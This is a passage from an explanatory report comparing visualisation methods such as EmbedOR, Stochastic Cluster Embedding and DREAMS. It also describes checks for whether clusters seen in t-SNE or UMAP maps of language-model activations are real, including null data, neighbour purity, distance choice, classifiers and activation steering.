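The user sets p, which is 3 in the main experiments. At curvature 1 the bracket is 0 and the energy is 1. At curvature 0 the bracket is 1 and the energy is 2. At curvature −1 the bracket is 1 + log 2/log 1.5 ≈ 2.71, and the energy is 2.71³ + 1 ≈ 20.9.

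| Other neighbours of x and y | W | Curvature | Length multiplied by (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None shared, but each neighbour of x has a link to a different neighbour of y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| None shared, and every neighbour of x is two steps from every neighbour of y | 2 | −1 | 20.9 |
| None shared, and the only route is through x and y | 3 | −2 | infinity |

This makes a stray link much less useful as a shortcut than it is in Isomap. A stray link of length 1 and curvature −1 counts as 20.9 units long, so a detour of 20 units through links with curvature 1 would be shorter. On a Swiss roll, the shortest path then tends to follow the sheet instead of jumping between turns. If only stray links connect two clusters, every path between them includes at least one, so the map places the clusters farther apart.

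With p = 0, every length doubles, so the distances match Isomap's except for scale. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced ORC-ManL, which deletes suspicious links. A fixed threshold can miss links that lie near it, so EmbedOR lengthens links gradually instead.

EmbedOR's last step converts path lengths into similarities with t-SNE's perplexity search, then fits the map with a version of UMAP's cross-entropy. The search removes differences in scale, as it does in t-SNE. Saidi and colleagues mapped three Gaussian clusters, the widest five times as wide as the narrowest, and EmbedOR showed the difference in width no better than t-SNE or UMAP did. Bergam and colleagues proved only for t-SNE that a map can't reveal how strong the clusters are, but a reader has no better reason to measure gaps on an EmbedOR map than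 on a t-SNE map.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee applies to points drawn uniformly from a shape made of several separate pieces. The pieces must be farther apart than the radius within which the graph links points, so no link would join two pieces without noise. Noise then adds random links, and each point must have less than about a 14% chance of receiving any.

Under these conditions, Saidi and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability for large samples. Two points in the same piece are at most as far apart in the new distances as they are along the piece. Two points in different pieces are more than

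$$\frac{c}{7}\,\mathcal{E}(-\tfrac{1}{2};p)$$

apart, where c is the smallest gap between pieces and 7 is a constant by which EmbedOR divides all lengths. The second bound grows without limit as p grows, while the first does not change. With a large enough p, the distances therefore meet the conditions under which Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE separates clusters.

At p = 3, the energy for curvature −1/2 is 6.0, so the second bound is 0.86c, which is too weak to be useful if the pieces are wider than the gap between them. For 2,000 points in pieces 1 unit across and 0.5 apart, with the two closest points 0.01 apart, the formula in the proof requires p to be at least 19. The required p rises with the number of points, and a researcher can't calculate it for real activations because it also depends on the unknown gap.

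The theorem requires the same conditions on early exaggeration as Arora and colleagues' result, and with ten clusters, meeting them takes at least about two million points. It also applies to t-SNE run on the new distances, whereas EmbedOR uses its own embedding step. Saidi and colleagues acknowledge this and regard such proofs as a motivation for the design. The University of Fribourg's *A More Trustworthy Way to Visualize Complex Data* (2026) quotes Bastian Grossenbacher-Rieck, one of the method's developers, as saying that researchers now have "a proof that we can trust" the pictures, but the proof does not support that claim for an ordinary plot.

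Activations may not fit the assumptions either. The noise model poorly describes Gaussian clusters that spread into every dimension, and there is no reason to expect a network's activations to cover their space evenly.

### Results in both directions

Saidi and colleagues added noise to four simple shapes, mapped them, and compared distances on the maps with distances along the noiseless shapes. They treated points on separate pieces as very far apart. The table gives the rank correlations between the two sets of distances.

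| Method | Circles | Swiss roll | Tori | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedOR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| EmbedOR with Isomap's distances | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| UMAP after ORC-ManL deletes links | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| t-SNE | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| UMAP | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Isomap | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The methods in the first two rows differ only in their use of curvature, which accounts for most of EmbedOR's lead on the circles, the roll and the tori. The comparison also gave t-SNE and UMAP an advantage, because they used their best settings for each shape while EmbedOR used its defaults.

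Curvature hardly helped on the tree, which is a connected shape with branches. Isomap and UMAP did clearly better there. Deleting links worked better than lengthening them on the circles and the roll, but worse on the tree. EmbedOR is therefore strongest when stray links join parts that are far apart. A researcher who doesn't know whether the activations form clusters or branches can't assume that it is the best choice.

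Some of the scores on real data favour EmbedOR by design. One measures how far each map stretches the shortest third of the links, as ranked by EmbedOR's own distance. EmbedOR is designed to keep these links short, so its lead over UMAP on all five data sets is unsurprising. On the MNIST digits, it only tied with t-SNE, which doesn't use that distance.

A score based on time is more independent. For stem cells collected at different stages of development, distances on the EmbedOR map had a rank correlation of 0.65 with differences in time. The best of many t-SNE maps reached 0.63, the best UMAP map 0.61, and PHATE, a method designed for developmental trajectories, 0.57. EmbedOR's lead over t-SNE is small, though it again used its default settings.

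### Marking torn regions on another map

A researcher can use EmbedOR's distances without its map by taking the shortest third of the links under those distances and drawing them as lines on an existing t-SNE or UMAP plot. A long line suggests that the map has separated two points that belong together. On a UMAP map of MNIST, such lines connected the distant clusters of 4s and 1s, and of 7s and 1s, which are digits that people can also confuse.

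The marks are useful only if short links seldom join different clusters. Saidi and colleagues counted the links between different clusters, first among all links and then among the shortest third. Any third chosen at random would also contain fewer of these links, so the table includes the count for a random third as well.

| Shape | Bridging links in the full graph | Expected in a random third | In the shortest third |
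|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 139.7 | 47 | 1.9 |
| Tori | 623.0 | 208 | 54.8 |
| Moons | 166.8 | 56 | 10.2 |

The reduction beyond chance is about 25-fold for the circles but only about fourfold for the tori. For blood cells, the number of links between cell types fell almost sevenfold, a little over twice the reduction expected by chance. Links between clusters tend to be long, so keeping only the shortest third by ordinary distance might have removed many of them too. The counts don't separate that effect from the effect of curvature.

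The marks can reveal a false separation, but they help much less with a false merge. If a map places two unconnected clusters on top of each other, the graph has no link between them to draw, so the overlap does not look like an error.

### The cost of running EmbedOR

For n points with k neighbours each, the running time grows roughly as

$$n^2(k + \log n) + nk^4.$$

The first term comes from the shortest paths and the second from the curvatures. Doubling the number of neighbours makes the curvature step take about 16 times as long. EmbedOR also stores a number for every pair of points. At four bytes per number, that takes about 2.5 gigabytes for 25,000 points, the number used in several of the experiments, and would take 4 terabytes for a million activation vectors.

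Saidi and colleagues tried three shortcuts. Estimating path lengths from landmark points, 1% to 10% of the data, barely changed the maps. Using only a sample of the pairs lowered the correlations to about the level of an average t-SNE or UMAP map. The third shortcut replaces Ollivier-Ricci curvature with Forman curvature, which is quicker to compute. *Community Detection on Networks with Ricci Flow* describes Forman curvature as less geometrical and reports that it was less satisfactory for detecting clusters. In EmbedOR, Forman curvature worked slightly better on the Swiss roll but cut the correlation on the tree from 0.81 to 0.57. Favrot (2026) reports in *IICD Researchers Develop a More Robust Method for Visualizing High Dimensional Datasets* that the team now wants to make EmbedOR work on much larger data sets.

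### Stochastic Cluster Embedding: a weaker push

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Cluster Embedding*, kept t-SNE's similarities p_ij and changed the balance between its pull and its push. If w_ij is again the similarity 1/(1 + d²) on the map, both methods can be written with the same cost:

$$-\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log w_{ij} \;+\; s\sum_{i\ne j} w_{ij}$$

The first sum pulls similar points together, and the second pushes all points apart with a strength s, which the software updates as the map changes. Let A be the average of w over all pairs and L its average over linked pairs, weighted by p. Then

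$$s_{\text{t-SNE}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)A}, \qquad s_{\text{SCE}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)\cdot\frac{1}{2}(A+L)}.$$

At the start, all points lie close together, so A and L are both near 1 and the methods behave alike. As linked points gather, L becomes much larger than A and the repulsion in Stochastic Cluster Embedding (SCE) weakens. With A = 0.01 and L = 0.5, it is about 25 times weaker than in t-SNE. The map then contracts and A rises until the two forces balance. The paper once calls this weakened repulsion "extra repulsion", but its own derivation gives less repulsion.

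Dividing the push by 25 affects that balance in the same way as multiplying the pull by 25, so any map on which SCE settles is also a balanced map for t-SNE with some fixed exaggeration. SCE's novelty is finding the amount automatically. Yang and colleagues also ran t-SNE with a fixed factor of 12, which revealed some clusters in the spacecraft and engine readings but broke others into pieces. Those data may need a different factor, or the two optimisers may have reached different layouts.

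SCE showed compact, separate clusters on all six data sets tested, including the five on which t-SNE had shown none. UMAP separated the ten engines but showed no clusters in the forest radar data. SCE also handled 11 million particle collisions, far more than EmbedOR could store.

To check the clusters, Yang and colleagues outlined them by hand on the SCE maps and sorted the table of input similarities by outlined group. Most links fell inside the groups. This shows that SCE did not mix unrelated points, but continuous data with no separate clusters could pass the same test. For example, if 10,000 points along a line are each linked to the five nearest on either side, and the line is cut into ten equal pieces, only 135 of about 50,000 links cross a cut. About 99.7% of the links fall inside the pieces, even though the line has no gaps.

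They also collected 340 answers for each of four data sets from people who moved a slider to change s and chose the map that showed the clusters best. The median choice had a weaker push than t-SNE's for all four data sets, and SCE's value was closer to it than t-SNE's was. The participants saw only the maps and knew they were looking for clusters, so their answers show which maps look most clearly clustered, and they could have chosen a map with false gaps.

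### DREAMS: t-SNE with springs to a PCA map

t-SNE gives two clusters with no links between them no ideal distance. Kury, Kobak and Damrich (2025), in *DREAMS*, supply one by tying every point to its own position on a PCA map:

$$(1-\lambda)\,C_{\text{t-SNE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \|y_i - a\tilde{y}_i\|^2$$

Here ỹ_i is the PCA position of point i, and a scales the PCA map to the current size of the t-SNE map. The second term acts like a spring whose force grows with distance, while t-SNE's push fades, so two clusters can't keep drifting apart. Setting λ to 0 gives t-SNE, and setting it to 1 gives PCA. The default is 0.15.

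Kury and colleagues scored the maps by the recall of each point's ten nearest neighbours and by the rank correlation between map distances and original distances. On mouse cortex cells, DREAMS reached a recall of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.89. Without the rescaling, these fell to 0.27 and 0.53.

The score in the next table is the average of the two measures, each scaled from 0 for the worst method tested to 1 for the best. A method that is best on one measure and worst on the other therefore gets 0.5. The second row is for a map made with multidimensional scaling (MDS) instead of PCA.

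| Method | Mouse cortex cells | Human brain development | Roundworm development | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAMS | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DREAMS with MDS | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| t-SNE | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| PCA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The gain is large where the clusters form broader groups, such as the main classes of brain cell. On MNIST, DREAMS did no better than t-SNE, which Kury and colleagues attribute to the digits having no prominent arrangement. An image classifier whose classes are nearly equidistant would probably give the same result, because PCA would show no meaningful arrangement for DREAMS to preserve.

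DREAMS also inherits PCA's errors. If PCA places two distant clusters on top of each other, the springs pull both towards the same spot, against t-SNE's push to separate them. The roundworm scores show how much the choice of reference map can matter. Kury and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, and DREAMS was slower than most of the methods they compared it with.

### Activations that form a continuum

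A layer's activations might change smoothly from one kind of input to another, without forming real clusters. These methods were tested on cells, images, measurements and simple shapes rather than activations, but their formulas suggest what map each would produce in this case.

EmbedOR can break a continuum if the graph is too sparse. If the four statements evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are each linked only to the next, the middle link joins points whose other neighbours, at 0 and 3, are three steps apart. That link has a curvature of −2, so EmbedOR would make it infinitely long and split the evenly spaced row in two. In a long row where each point is linked to the seven nearest on either side, the curvature ranges from 0.77 for the shortest links to −0.15 for the longest. EmbedOR multiplies the lengths of these links by 1.0 to 2.7, following the same pattern all along the row, so no gap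 appears.

Uneven sampling is the greater danger. If a researcher's prompts include many short and many long texts but few of medium length, only a few points connect two dense regions. The links through those points may have negative curvature, as stray links between clusters do, and EmbedOR would then widen a gap that came from the choice of prompts. In a round cloud with hundreds of dimensions, linked points probably share few neighbours, so curvature could be negative almost everywhere. At p = 3, a fall in curvature from −0.8 to −1.2 makes a link nearly three times as long, so small accidental differences could become visible in the map.

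SCE would probably draw an evenly linked continuum as a narrow band. Böhm and colleagues' chain of 20 clusters became continuous when they strengthened t-SNE's pull by a factor of 30, and SCE also strengthens the pull relative to the push. The band would look the same whether the activations changed smoothly or in small steps, so the map could falsely merge separate clusters. Where the links are sparser, the same strong pull could gather the points on either side into compact islands. Yang and colleagues chose data with clear blocks of similarity, so their results don't show how often this happens.

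DREAMS resists tearing a continuum that is visible in the PCA projection. In the earlier example of a point with one neighbour on each of two islands, t-SNE's loss was 1.9 lower with the point at either island than in the middle. If PCA places the point halfway, the default spring adds about 4.4 to the loss at either island and nothing in the middle, so the point stays in the middle. But if the continuum coils through many dimensions, PCA may place distant stretches of it on top of one another, and the springs then pull those stretches together.

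## How to check a cluster seen in a plot of activations

A researcher who sees two separate clusters in a plot of activations usually doesn't know whether the gap between them exists in the original activations. Some checks need only more maps and a little computing time. Others use the activation vectors directly, and the most demanding ones involve changing the activations inside the network and recording the effect on its output.

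### Repeat the map

The easiest check is to draw the map again with a different random seed, a different perplexity or a random subset of the data. If the gap around the cluster appears in only some of the maps, a map alone is not evidence that the gap exists in the activations. Each run also has to continue until the layout stops changing. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows that t-SNE runs stopped after 10 to 120 steps can draw a cluster as a line or a single dot.

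In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) run UMAP up to 1,000 times, align every map with the first one, and plot each point at its median position on a single map. They can also draw ellipses around each point's average position. The inner ellipse covers about 39% of the point's positions and the outer one about 99%. If a point moves between two groups from run to run, its ellipse is long, which is a sign that it shouldn't be assigned to either group.

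Across 31 data sets, the median maps scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures. Nylund and colleagues write that a median position always comes from one of the runs, but this isn't always true if the software takes the median of each coordinate separately. For example, if three runs place a point at (0, 10), (5, 0) and (10, 5), its median position is (5, 5), where no run placed it.

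Agreement between runs can also be misleading. UMAP produced almost the same map of a single three-dimensional Gaussian cloud on every run, with dense and empty regions that came from chance variation in the sample. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run reduced this problem with little effect on the quality scores, but larger amounts destroyed local detail. Varying the perplexity can't reveal a constant added to all squared distances, because such a constant has no effect on t-SNE at any perplexity.

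### Run the same method on data without clusters

A method may draw islands for any data of a certain kind. To find out, a researcher can make artificial data that resemble the activations but should have no clusters, and map them in the same way. There are two common recipes:

- *Matched Gaussian.* Draw points from a single Gaussian cloud with the same average and covariance matrix as the activations.
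- *Shuffled coordinates.* Shuffle each neuron's values among the inputs, separately for each neuron. Every neuron keeps its own distribution of values, but the relations between neurons disappear.

Suppose the activations form two equal clusters, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 6 apart. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.2 along the line between the centres. Halfway between them, it is about 28 times as dense as the real data, so it has no gap there. If a map of points sampled from this Gaussian also shows two islands, the islands in the original map are poor evidence of clusters.

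Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, used both recipes on data from outside AI. Khipus are knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. Contreras described 619 of them with 27 numbers each, and an algorithm found three clusters on a UMAP map. Contreras then put 1,000 artificial data sets of each kind through the same procedure and counted how many had a silhouette score at least as high as the real data.

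| Where Contreras measured the silhouette | Real score | Shuffled data sets that scored as high | Gaussian data sets that scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the map | 0.82 | 16% | None |
| In the original 27 dimensions | 0.06 | 95% | 4% |

The silhouette score of 0.82 on the map is not strong evidence of a cluster, because about one in six shuffled data sets matched it. The Gaussian comparison gave a different result, probably because many of the khipu measurements were zero, unlike the values in a Gaussian cloud. The two comparisons could also differ for a layer whose neurons often have activations of exactly zero.

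The khipu clusters followed how completely cataloguers had recorded the direction of the cords' twist. A simple decision rule based only on missing records predicted a khipu's cluster correctly 91% of the time, compared with 72% for always guessing the largest cluster. Prompt length, template and source are obvious things to check in the same way when activations form clusters.

Neither method is conclusive. Activations without clusters differ from a matched Gaussian if they lie on a curved sheet, and from shuffled data if the neurons are correlated. Shuffling can also leave real clusters in place. In the earlier example of true and false statements, the third neuron was always 0 or 5, so the shuffled data would still have two groups.

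### Measure the groups in activation space

Besides the silhouette score, a useful measure in activation space is *neighbour purity*, the share of each point's k nearest neighbours there that belong to its own group:

$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\{j \in N_k(i) : c_j = c_i\}|}{k}$$

Here c_i is the group of point i, and N_k(i) is again the set of its k nearest neighbours. The neighbourhood hit that Rauber and colleagues reported is the same calculation, but with the nearest neighbours on the map.

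Suppose a t-SNE map of 2,000 activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer shows two clusters, one of 1,000 French prompts and one of 1,000 German prompts. The silhouette score is 0.8 on the map but 0.04 in activation space, and the neighbour purity for k = 30 is 0.97.

A silhouette score of 0.8 means that a prompt in the other language is typically five times as far away as one in the same language. A score of 0.04 means it is only about 4% farther away. This difference is so consistent that about 29 of each prompt's 30 nearest neighbours are still in its own language. Two round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 9.3 apart would give a similar score and neighbour count. Their points would typically be 32 apart within a cluster and 33.3 apart between clusters.

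Points in the two groups have different neighbours, but the distances between the groups are barely larger than the distances within them. The researcher can report that the layer distinguishes the two languages, but the wide gap on the map is a false separation.

Groups can have high purity without a gap between them. Cutting a line of 2,000 evenly spaced points in half gives two groups with a purity of 0.996 and a silhouette score of 0.63. Unequal group sizes also raise purity. If 97% of the points belong to one group, purity is about 0.94 even when the groups are completely mixed. The groups should come from labels rather than from circles drawn around islands on the map, because t-SNE places neighbours together and groups drawn this way would have high purity almost automatically.

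### Choose a distance

These scores depend on how the researcher measures distance. A few very large coordinates can distort both Euclidean (straight-line) distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) follows a common definition in calling an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but none above 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with very large activations, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance.

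A large coordinate that hardly changes between inputs makes all vectors point in nearly the same direction. If two perpendicular vectors of length 1 both gain a coordinate of 10, their cosine rises from 0 to 100/101 ≈ 0.99, but their Euclidean distance stays the same. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this effect to explain high cosines between unusual activation vectors in image networks. If the large coordinate varies between inputs, it dominates Euclidean distance too.

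The same cosine can mean different things in different models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested how well 19 similarity measures agreed with labels for the similarity of sentence pairs, using 19 text encoders, including several large language models. In the ten encoders with well-spread variance, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation by only 0.001. In the other nine, where a few directions dominated the variance, it improved on cosine's average of 0.324 by 0.055. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences.

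The best alternatives to cosine compared the rank order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences, which both limit the influence of any single large coordinate. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. When Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from the nine encoders, cosine's score rose to 0.417 and the alternatives' advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. Silhouette scores and purity depend on the same distances, although these tests did not involve clusters.

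The length of a vector can also carry information that cosine distance ignores. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) used the movement of activations between layers and over time to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine for the Qwen3 reasoning models, but cosine worked as well or better for some other models. It is sensible to repeat the measurements with both distances, and again without the dominant coordinates. At least one version should use the same distance as the map, because otherwise a disagreement with the map may come from the difference in distance rather than from the projection.

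Neighbours can be misleading even with a well-chosen distance, because distances in many dimensions concentrate around similar values. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) compared the final activation vectors of 50,000 short passages in each of five language models. In one test with Pythia, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. They also found hubs, which they defined as points among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. Many passages had hubs as neighbours without being similar to them in meaning, which could lower the purity of real groups.

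To predict the next token, a model compares a passage's vector with a vector for each possible token, not with the vectors of other passages, and turns the results into probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that distances based on these probabilities do not concentrate unless the predictions become nearly uniform. Two passages that are far apart by a researcher's measure may therefore lead to nearly the same prediction.

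Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. The centres of k clusters span at most k − 1 dimensions. In *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*, Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026) tested reduction to k − 1 dimensions and two milder reductions on 1,165 artificial and 20 real data sets. They concluded that the right method and number of dimensions depend on the shape of the data and the clustering algorithm. They left out t-SNE and UMAP because the results of those methods vary with chance and settings.

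### Find where the map went wrong

t-SNE and UMAP can lose a cluster either in the graph of neighbours or in its layout on the plane. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the graph before the layout, using labels for the expected clusters. For each point they calculate two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{weight of links to points with the same label}}{\text{weight of all links}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{T + \alpha F + (1-\alpha)G}$$

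For a given point, T is the number of points with the same label that have a direct link to it, and F is the number that don't. G is the number of points with the same label that aren't connected to it by any path through points with that label. With α = 1, full recall requires a direct link to every point with the same label, while with α = 0 such a path to each is enough.

Precision is a weighted form of neighbour purity. If it is low, the graph already mixes the labels, and we can't expect the layout to separate them. If both scores are high but the map splits or mixes a group, the layout is the likely cause.

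Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the scores on three separate clusters of 50 points each. At perplexity 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments. At perplexity 68, both scores were perfect for every α, and the map showed three clear clusters. At perplexity 149, precision fell to 0.37, close to the 0.33 expected by chance.

They also examined 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, in eight labelled bundles. One UMAP map split a bundle in two and placed another bundle between the parts. Recall at α = 0 was very high for the split bundle, so its fibres were connected in the graph, and a second run with the same settings kept them together. These results are good evidence that the separation was false. However, a single weak link between two real clusters with the same label also gives perfect recall at α = 0, so the score should be checked at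 higher values of α too.

In a third data set, sensor recordings of six human activities, the graph mixed most of the labels. It seemed to contain three groups instead of six, so the layout did not cause the missing clusters.

Researchers can also use the scores to choose a perplexity. For the nerve fibres, the search gave 606, far above the usual range, though one bundle needed 1,331 to become fully connected. Tuning the perplexity this way selects the graph that best fits the expected labels, so the resulting map isn't independent evidence for them.

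*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the area around each point. It uses the point's nearest neighbours in the original space to fit a linear rule that converts steps in that space into steps on the map, giving closer neighbours more weight. The largest singular value of the rule's matrix is the greatest factor by which the rule multiplies the length of any step.

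In the earlier example, the map moved statements at 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 6 and 7. The statement at 1 was originally 1 away from each of its neighbours. On the map, it is still 1 away from one but 5 away from the other. Its best-fitting factor is 3, which indicates stretching next to the false gap.

This measure correlates with a simpler one, which divides a point's average distance to its neighbours on the map by the original average distance. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 across seven data sets. Both measures use the same neighbours, so some correlation is expected. On a t-SNE map of MNIST digits, a point with a high score had its original neighbours scattered across the map, while a point with a low score had them close by.

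Meneses and colleagues use the same linear rule to estimate which features determine a point's position. They mapped activations from VGG16, an image network they had trained further on photographs of cats and dogs. Some small islands contained both animals, so colouring the map only by animal would not have explained them. The method traced these islands to features for grids and wire fences.

The scale of a t-SNE map is arbitrary, so a factor of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other points on the same map. The measure also uses only original neighbours, so it can't detect when two unrelated groups land on the same spot. The short links that *EmbedOR* draws over other maps have the same limitation. The measure would also miss most of the exaggerated gap between the French and German prompts, because few of either group's neighbours are in the other group.

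### Fit a linear classifier

A linear classifier can find differences between groups that are hard to detect from the distances between vectors. As a second invented example, suppose two groups of vectors from a 512-neuron layer have centres 1 apart along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 along that direction. Along each of the other 511 directions, both groups have the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.

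The two groups differ along a direction with a variance of only 0.26, less than any other direction, so PCA drops it and the groups overlap completely on the map. The groups are also hard to detect from distances in activation space. But the overlap on the map is a false merge, because a boundary halfway between the groups' centres is 5 standard deviations from each, and fewer than one vector in a million falls on the wrong side.

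| Invented case | Silhouette on the map | Silhouette in activation space | Neighbour purity | Classifier on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French and German prompts, t-SNE | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.97 | Almost perfect |
| Two groups that overlap in PCA | About 0 | 0.0005 | About 0.5 | Almost perfect |
| Evenly spaced line cut in half, accurate map | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.996 | Almost perfect |

The classifier does equally well on the line, which has no gap. A researcher can look for a gap by plotting new activation vectors along the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The vectors form two separate humps in the first two cases and an even band in the third.

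The classifier must be tested on vectors that weren't used to train it, because a flat boundary can separate almost any 513 points in 512 dimensions, however they are labelled. Perfect accuracy on a few hundred training vectors is therefore not evidence that the cluster is real.

The new inputs must also be independent of the training inputs. Contreras trained a classifier to predict where khipus came from, and it reached an F1 score of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. When each cataloguer's records were kept entirely in either the training data or the test data, the score fell to 0.008. Part of the drop was unavoidable because one label occurred in only one cataloguer's records, so the classifier had no examples of it to learn from when those records were in the test data. But we cannot tell from the first score whether the classifier had learned about khipus or about cataloguers. For language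 models, prompts from the same template should likewise all be in either the training data or the test data.

### Change the activations

To test whether the network uses a difference that a classifier detects, researchers can move activations along the direction that separates the groups and see whether the output changes as expected.

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) did this for negation in six language models in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. For each language, they recorded activations for 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They took the average difference within the pairs as a direction. While a model translated other sentences, they added 2, 4 or 6 times this direction to the activations of the source sentence in one layer, or subtracted it.

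When Gemma 3 4B translated from English, adding the direction inserted a negation in 98% of cases, and subtracting it removed one in 88%. A translation counted only if it stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content. Random directions of the same length typically added no negations, and removed one in at most 8% of cases for any model and language. This comparison is essential because a large enough change in any direction may disrupt a network.

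The direction can therefore control negation. The evidence that the models normally rely on it is somewhat weaker, because the researchers pushed the activations at least twice as far as the average difference between the sentences. A failed intervention would also be hard to interpret, because the network might store the same information in other directions or layers.

The experiment also shows why distance is a poor guide to what a network uses. In the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3, a single coordinate accounted for 84% to 93% of the squared length of the negation directions. This coordinate made the directions from different languages look almost identical. In the 4B model, their average cosine was 0.96, but it fell to 0.64 when Nguyen and colleagues set the coordinate to zero. Yet removing the coordinate from the interventions changed their success rates by an average of half a percentage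 point or less. The researchers had multiplied the remaining coordinates by 2.5 to 3.8 to restore the original length. The result therefore shows that the models can add or remove a negation without a push along that coordinate, but the coordinate may still have some effect.
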